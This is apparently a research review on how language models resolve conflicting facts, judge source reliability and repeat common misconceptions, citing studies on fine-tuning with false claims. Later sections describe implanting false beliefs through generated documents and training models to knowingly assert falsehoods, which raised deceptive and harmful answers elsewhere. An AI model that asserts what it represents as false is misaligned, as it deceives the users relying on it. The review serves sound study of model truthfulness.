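TechNews was three times as likely to be right as BusinessNews, so a reasoner who could give only one answer should have chosen TechNews every time. The model's preference for TechNews at 75% was therefore not excessive, though it may look that way. The effect is much stronger than in Pythia, but the task was also easier because GPT-3 only had to recall a description, not use it. When the researchers asked it to act on the more reliable source's description, the early results were inconclusive.

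Evidence from a newer model is less encouraging. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents supporting a false claim, such as that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F. They rewrote the documents into versions where the people and institutions were well known, invented but believable, or missing. This made no real difference to how far the model accepted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced acceptance somewhat on some of the tests. Acceptance depended much more on whether the documents stated the claim clearly and stayed consistent with the same background story.

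Slocum and colleagues did not first teach the model which sources were reliable, and all 40,000 of their documents agreed about the claim, so a source's reputation could make little difference. This result is therefore not a failed replication, but it does suggest that a respected name adds little to a claim when every new document already agrees.

Labels with an obvious meaning can fail too. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned on documents explicitly marked as fictional still treat the documents' core claims as true. A random string of characters worked for Krasheninnikov and colleagues, possibly because their training made the string useful, since a model that absorbed definitions with the unreliable tag would have answered the training questions badly. If nothing else in the training data depends on a warning, a model may learn to reproduce it without learning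 to discount the claims that follow.

*Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) makes a related argument about preference training, which rewards a model for choosing one reply over another. Suppose the examples reward a model for resisting users who merely assert that it is wrong, and for changing its answer when they give reasons. The examples would be the same if the reliable and unreliable users were swapped, so the model cannot learn from them who is reliable. The researchers instead included each source's reliability in the data and rewarded the model for changing its answer only when the source's reliability exceeded the model's own confidence.

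After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the right choice 84% of the time. It followed the stated reliability figure over the source's prestige, even for figures it had not seen in training. Gemma 3 12B broke this rule when it deferred to an adviser who was right only half the time. The two tests used different models and tasks, but a model can evidently learn the rule if its training data shows how reliable each source is.

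### When most of the text is wrong

In these experiments, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with other text. Agreement is a useful guide when most of the other text is right, but if that text repeats a popular error, a source that corrects the error will look less reliable than the sources that share it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) suggests that training may not filter out the false claims at all if they also form a coherent system.

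The corroboration in Li and colleagues' experiment was also weak. The nine uncredited biographies gave the same account in nine templates, with nothing to show whether they came from nine witnesses or one. That difference should affect how much the biographies count as evidence, but the researchers did not vary it. Models do count repetition in the prompt as support. Schuster and colleagues reversed a preference for official sources by showing a less official table twice. If models do the same in training, they could come to treat an outlet as reliable because many websites copy it.

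Relying on agreement also favours old facts over new ones. When Matt Garman took over Amazon Web Services, years of text still named earlier heads, and an outlet that reported the change promptly would have disagreed with most of it. A model could correct for this if it kept track of when it learned each fact. *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, found that after a model was fine-tuned on several datasets in sequence, simple classifiers could identify from its internal vectors whether it had learned something early or late, with about 90% accuracy. This does not show that models use the information to settle conflicts, and the order of training may not match the order of events.

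It is also unclear whether these results explain what happens in pretraining. Li and colleagues used small, artificial datasets repeated many times, whereas the features that mark reliable text on the web are numerous and only loosely tied to truth. The experiments showed that corroboration can create or reverse a preference during fine-tuning, but not that it created LLaMA2's original preference for newspapers. LLaMA2 may instead have been trained on more biographical facts in that style. Testing this would require pretraining otherwise identical models on large collections of text that differ in which styles are well corroborated. Li and colleagues did not attempt this because of the computation required.

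## True answers and common errors held in the same weights

Researchers can control how often each version of a fact appears in invented biographies, but not in ordinary pretraining data. The web contains both the folk belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and articles explaining that it doesn't, so a model can learn both answers.

### Popular errors and rare facts

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models give true answers or repeat common errors, using 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception or superstition. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, was truthful on 58% of them at best, compared with 94% for people. Larger models in the same family were usually less truthful, although they did better on ordinary trivia questions with a similar form. Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehoods" for mistakes that a model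 learns from human text.

While writing the test, the researchers dropped many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, which made the set harder for GPT-3 in particular. But the trend with size also appeared in other model families, so this filtering probably doesn't explain it.

The 58% came from a prompt that asked for accurate and helpful answers. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, GPT-3 was truthful only about a fifth of the time. Some of the improvement may have come from caution, since a reply such as "I have no comment" counted as truthful. Even so, both prompts were run on the same weights, so the results from the standard prompt understated how often GPT-3 could avoid a popular error.

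For obscure facts, the problem is more often that the model never learned the answer. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mentioned both a trivia question's subject and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten such documents and over 55% of those with around 10,000. The researchers also retrained a smaller model without some of the documents, and its accuracy on the matching questions fell, so the documents were at least part of the cause.

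This method counts every document in which the two names appear together, whatever it says about them, so a page that debunks a myth counts the same as one that repeats it. The method therefore shows how much text a model needs to learn an association, but not which of two well-documented answers the model will give.

### Finding the second answer

The simplest way to look for a second answer is to reword the question. Sun and colleagues did this to find each model's firm answers, but they kept only the consistent answers, which removed the questions for which a model's memory holds competing answers.

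*Where Knowledge Collides* deliberately trains conflicting answers into a model by continuing its pretraining on pairs of biographies that differ in one detail, such as where a person studied. The study then gives the model an unfinished sentence ("Niels Cavalli studies at University of") and tracks the scores of both universities through the network. The scores show the losing answer too, which a written reply would leave out.

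In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four open base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 8,746 real changes of office-holder from Wikidata, including heads of state, chief executives and football coaches. They asked each model who held the post, first with no date and then "as of" a date when the newer person held it. They counted a conflict when the model gave the older name a higher probability than the newer one without the date, but a lower probability with it.

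When the question gave no date, the models preferred the older name in 53% to 54% of all cases, close to chance. In many of those cases, the model had not really learned the newer name, so the researchers kept only cases where it gave that name a reasonable probability after the dated question. Conflicts made up 4.1% to 10.3% of the remaining cases, depending on the model.

A prompt that began with a date produced the newer name in 61% to 81% of the conflicts. This is weak evidence of the date's effect, because these cases had been selected as ones where a dated question favoured the newer name. The tests inside the network are more informative. Copying the internal vector from the dated question into the undated one, at the most effective layer, changed the answer in 72% to 85% of cases. Adding the average effect of a date to the vector changed 29% to 62% of the answers, while adding a random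 vector of the same size changed 18% to 31%. The date therefore has a specific effect, but the two names must often have been nearly tied, since a random change could reverse so many answers.

The models' internal vectors were much less useful for finding the conflicts. A classifier trained to detect them scored between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An operator could add a date to every question but could not reliably tell which questions needed one.

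### Disputed and changing facts

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, asked whether a model that has learned conflicting answers to a question is more or less likely to accept a document. They compared 2,500 questions about static facts, 2,495 about facts that had changed over time, and 694 about disputed facts. They couldn't search the models' training text, so they used editing histories as a guide to its contents. They counted a fact as changing if its Wikidata entry had more than one edit, and took the disputed facts from Wikipedia articles where editors had reversed each other's changes.

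To measure how divided a model was, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "New York" and "New York City" would not count as a disagreement. They then calculated the semantic entropy:

semantic entropy ≈ average over groups of −ln p(group)

Here p(group) is the combined probability of the sampled answers in a group. One group with a probability of 90% gives an entropy of 0.11, and two groups with 45% each give 0.80. The table shows the entropy without a document, and how often the model adopted a document's answer when it differed from its own.

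| Type of fact | Entropy, Llama 2 | Entropy, Mistral | Entropy, Qwen2 | Persuaded, Llama 2 | Persuaded, Mistral | Persuaded, Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 17.7 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 78.4% | 70.5% | 61.5% |
| Changing | 17.4 | 11.7 | 11.1 | 61.0% | 51.6% | 44.8% |
| Disputed | 19.0 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 63.8% | 62.5% | 59.5% |

Marjanović and colleagues conclude that the models' memories conflict more on changing and disputed facts than on static ones, and that documents are less effective at correcting them. The entropies only weakly support the first claim. Llama 2 had lower entropy on changing facts than on static ones, and Qwen2's entropy was almost the same on disputed and static facts.

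The entropies are also far too high to reflect disagreement alone. Ten equally likely groups that covered every possible answer would score 2.3. A score of 17.7 corresponds to a typical group probability of about one in 50 million. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long sentence has a tiny probability even if the model would almost always state the same fact. Length and wording therefore probably account for much of the entropy. This may be why entropy had essentially no correlation with how much a document changed the model's answers (0.003 for Llama 2 on changing facts).

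The second claim has clearer numbers behind it, but Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, give reasons to doubt it. They found that the number of edits is a poor guide to whether a fact changes. A film's director doesn't change, for example, but an editor may correct or clarify the entry several times. They also found an error in the scoring code that had roughly halved the models' measured accuracy without a document. With the error fixed, Llama 2 still correctly answered only 23% of the static questions and 18% of the changing ones. On most of these questions, the models may have had no correct memory to compete with a rival answer.

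Dey and colleagues then applied the same measure of persuasion to MuLan, a dataset that classifies facts as changeable or static by the type of relationship, not the number of edits. Here, documents shifted all three models further on changing facts than on static ones, reversing the earlier result. Mistral scored 5.9 on changing facts and 4.3 on static ones. Its scores on the original dataset had been nearly equal, at 5.7 and 5.8.

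The original passages about changing facts may have been harder to read, like the passages with several plausible answers in Kortukov and colleagues' test. When given a passage, Llama 2 was 85% accurate on static facts and 66% accurate on changing ones, averaged over true and altered passages.

### Adding contradictions by further training

In *ConflictBank*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained conflicting claims into the weights rather than inferring a conflict from editing histories. They continued pretraining three models on 1.06 billion tokens of generated text about facts from Wikidata. One version of the text contained only the original claims. In the others, the ratio of original to conflicting claims was 2:1, 1:1 or 2:3. They then asked multiple-choice questions and recorded how often each model chose the original answer.

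At 2:1, the original claims were still a clear majority. A model that had learned the proportions and always chose the more common answer would have lost nothing. But the rate of original answers fell by 41.5% in a Llama model and by 37.6% in Mistral-7B, and more conflicting text lowered it further. (The paper is inconsistent about which Llama model this was.)

Some of the fall may have more ordinary causes. Every version had the same length, so adding conflicting claims meant removing some of the original ones. Many of the "conflicting" claims also did not strictly contradict the originals. Some were dated in the future, such as the claim that Elon Musk runs Google in 2035, and others described a different person with the same name. If a question leaves out the date or the description, it could refer to either claim.

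When the researchers put a passage supporting the original answer in the prompt, the models returned to their earlier performance, however much conflicting text they had trained on. A passage supporting the opposite answer was just as effective. Qwen1.5-4B followed it 97.5% of the time when trained without the added conflicts and 98.4% when trained with them at 2:1, though the first figure left little room for an increase. When the prompt contained a passage on each side and the conflicting one came last, the rate at which the model followed the conflicting passage rose from 77.5% to 82.1%. This rise is the opposite of what Marjanović and colleagues found, but it is what the odds calculation predicts, since a weaker memory should be easier to override.

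### Surprising truths during pretraining

These experiments measure a model after training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed models through pretraining, using checkpoints (copies of the weights that the developers saved during training). They studied OLMo3, in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Apertus, in versions with 8 and 70 billion. The developers of both have released their training data.

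One of their tests is about truth. The prompt gives the model a series of claims with the correct label, all of them obvious. "The Renaissance began in Japan" is false, and "The heart pumps blood through the circulatory system" is true. Then comes a claim that is less obvious:

| Test set | Labelled examples in the prompt | Number of test claims | Test claim | Answer by plausibility | Correct answer |
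|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising truths | 8 | 287 | Silver is a better conductor of electricity than copper | False | True |
| Common misconceptions | 100 | 277 | Frogs are reptiles | True | False |

The rules "label what is true" and "label what sounds true" give the same answers for the obvious claims. They differ only on the test claims, which a model that labels what sounds true will get wrong.

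The model's score repeatedly fell and recovered between checkpoints, even after trillions of tokens of training, which suggests that training was not steadily improving its grasp of the truth. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping, and they found it in tests on other subjects too. The most dramatic example was an arithmetic test in which the answers in the prompt ran 1, 2, 3 and the model had to solve the next sum instead of continuing the count. OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

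The researchers ruled out several simple explanations. The same checkpoints had stable scores on ten ordinary benchmarks, so the models were not generally unstable. The swings also remained when they measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct answers. A single further training step barely changed the model's behaviour. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings in an arithmetic test but didn't remove them.

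Wen and colleagues suggest that circuits for the two rules compete for the network's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text determines which rule the model follows. A small experiment on the counting test supports the claim about recent text. They selected training text that had favoured either solving or counting earlier in the run, and further training on it stabilised the model in the intended direction. They did not repeat the experiment on the test of truth.

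That test has its own weakness, because the correct answer seems to be "True" for every surprising truth and "False" for every misconception, judging by the names of the two sets. A checkpoint that had become slightly more inclined to answer "True" to everything would appear to track truth on the first set and plausibility on the second. Good scores on both sets at the same checkpoint would be much stronger evidence, but performance on one dataset was generally a poor guide to performance on another within the same test.

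If the swings do reflect a change of rule, the model is unlikely to have forgotten that silver conducts better than copper and then relearned it a short time later, along with dozens of unrelated facts. More likely, the facts stayed in the weights and the model's use of them changed.

### Training a model to state what it holds false

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model retains a true answer when it is trained to give wrong ones. They had Qwen3.6-27B write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each level. A mildly wrong trivia answer is that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one is that it is floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

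On new questions, the fine-tuned models gave answers about as wrong as those they had trained on. But when the researchers gave them a multiple-choice question with the true answer and one wrong answer from each level, the models still assigned the true answer a higher probability than the kind of wrong answer they had learned to write.

The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to separate true statements from false ones, and its results were less reassuring. After fine-tuning, the probe was worse at distinguishing true answers from answers at the trained level of wrongness, and the decline was larger when the errors were more extreme. The training method may also explain the multiple-choice result. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, and all the training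 examples were ordinary questions and answers. The models may have learned to give wrong answers in that format but not when choosing from a list of options.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers changed one fact at a time. They used twelve well-known facts that the model already represented correctly, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, and built three sets of answers to the same kinds of question. The control set gave the true outcome. The second came from a model instructed to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. The third came from a model given a coherent account of a world where the false outcome had happened. They removed the instructions and the account before fine-tuning, so the new model saw only questions and answers.

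They then used the probe to measure how much of the original fact was left:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false ones) ÷ spread of scores on unrelated text

A positive number means that the probe still ranks the truth higher. All the models trained on a false outcome asserted it in their answers, but how much of the true fact survived varied widely. After training on the coherent account, the number was below zero for most facts, so the false version had replaced the true one. More of the true fact tended to survive training on instructed falsehoods. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that acceptance of an implanted claim depends on a consistent background story.

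Models that asserted the false outcome while still representing the true one also gave more harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Across the facts in the instructed set, the correlation between surviving belief in the true outcome and such answers was 0.96 on one set of questions, apparently leaving out Pluto, which didn't fit the pattern. Models trained on the true outcomes gave such answers at the same rate as before, so the format and repetition of the training did not cause the increase. In the earlier experiment with mathematics, the rate rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the most extreme.

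### A stored distinction or a choice of speaker

One interpretation of these results is that the weights encode a distinction between what is true and what people merely say, which the model can use in the right conditions, even after training to say the opposite. Another is that the model has learned to imitate many kinds of speaker, and the prompt determines which one it imitates. If so, GPT-3 repeated myths because a bare question looked like the start of a casual web page, and asking for accuracy made the text look like a more careful writer's work.

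Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) developed the second idea in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They propose that a model groups the writers of its training text into personas by features such as style, and that some personas are mostly truthful. When the prompt indicates a truthful persona, the model can give truthful answers even on subjects missing from that persona's training text.

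The paper has two main pieces of evidence. First, before a model had written any of its answer, a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be truthful, as we'd expect if the model had already picked a persona based on the question. Second, fine-tuning a model on true answers to some questions made it more truthful on unrelated ones. The researchers also trained models on synthetic arithmetic, where different "writers" followed different rules. These models extended truthfulness to new cases only if the truthful writers had something in common across the training data.

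The persona hypothesis explains the side effect in *Knowingly Wrong* fairly well. A speaker who confidently says what they know to be false is probably dishonest in other ways, whereas someone who says it sincerely may only be misinformed. In the experiments with graded errors, the internal directions associated with dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulation shifted most, and they shifted further as the errors grew. The hypothesis also fits the influence of small cues, such as a date in a question about an office-holder, or the words "Of course", which made Qwen3-14B rely more on its memory in the experiment by Fouilhé and colleagues.

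But the two readings are partly compatible. A model can't imitate a knowing liar without some record of the truth that the liar is avoiding. The multiple-choice results suggest that the model still had such a record after it was trained to lie. The main difference is that, under the persona hypothesis, the record's effect depends on who seems to be speaking.

None of these experiments cleanly separates truth from what most texts say. Nearly every page about the Brexit referendum reports that Leave won, so if this "belief" survives fine-tuning, the model may only be retaining the majority version. The surprising truths have the same problem, because pages that compare silver and copper probably get it right that silver conducts better, and textbooks don't call frogs reptiles. A model could pass Wen and colleagues' test by recalling what was written about frogs instead of evaluating how a claim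 sounds. *TruthfulQA* comes closer to separating the two because people do repeat its myths, but many web pages about knuckle-cracking were written to debunk the claim that it causes arthritis.

The two readings would predict different answers to a question on which careful writers had long shared the popular error and the evidence against it was scattered through texts on other subjects. A model that imitated careful writers would confidently repeat the error, and a prompt asking for accuracy would make it more likely to do so.
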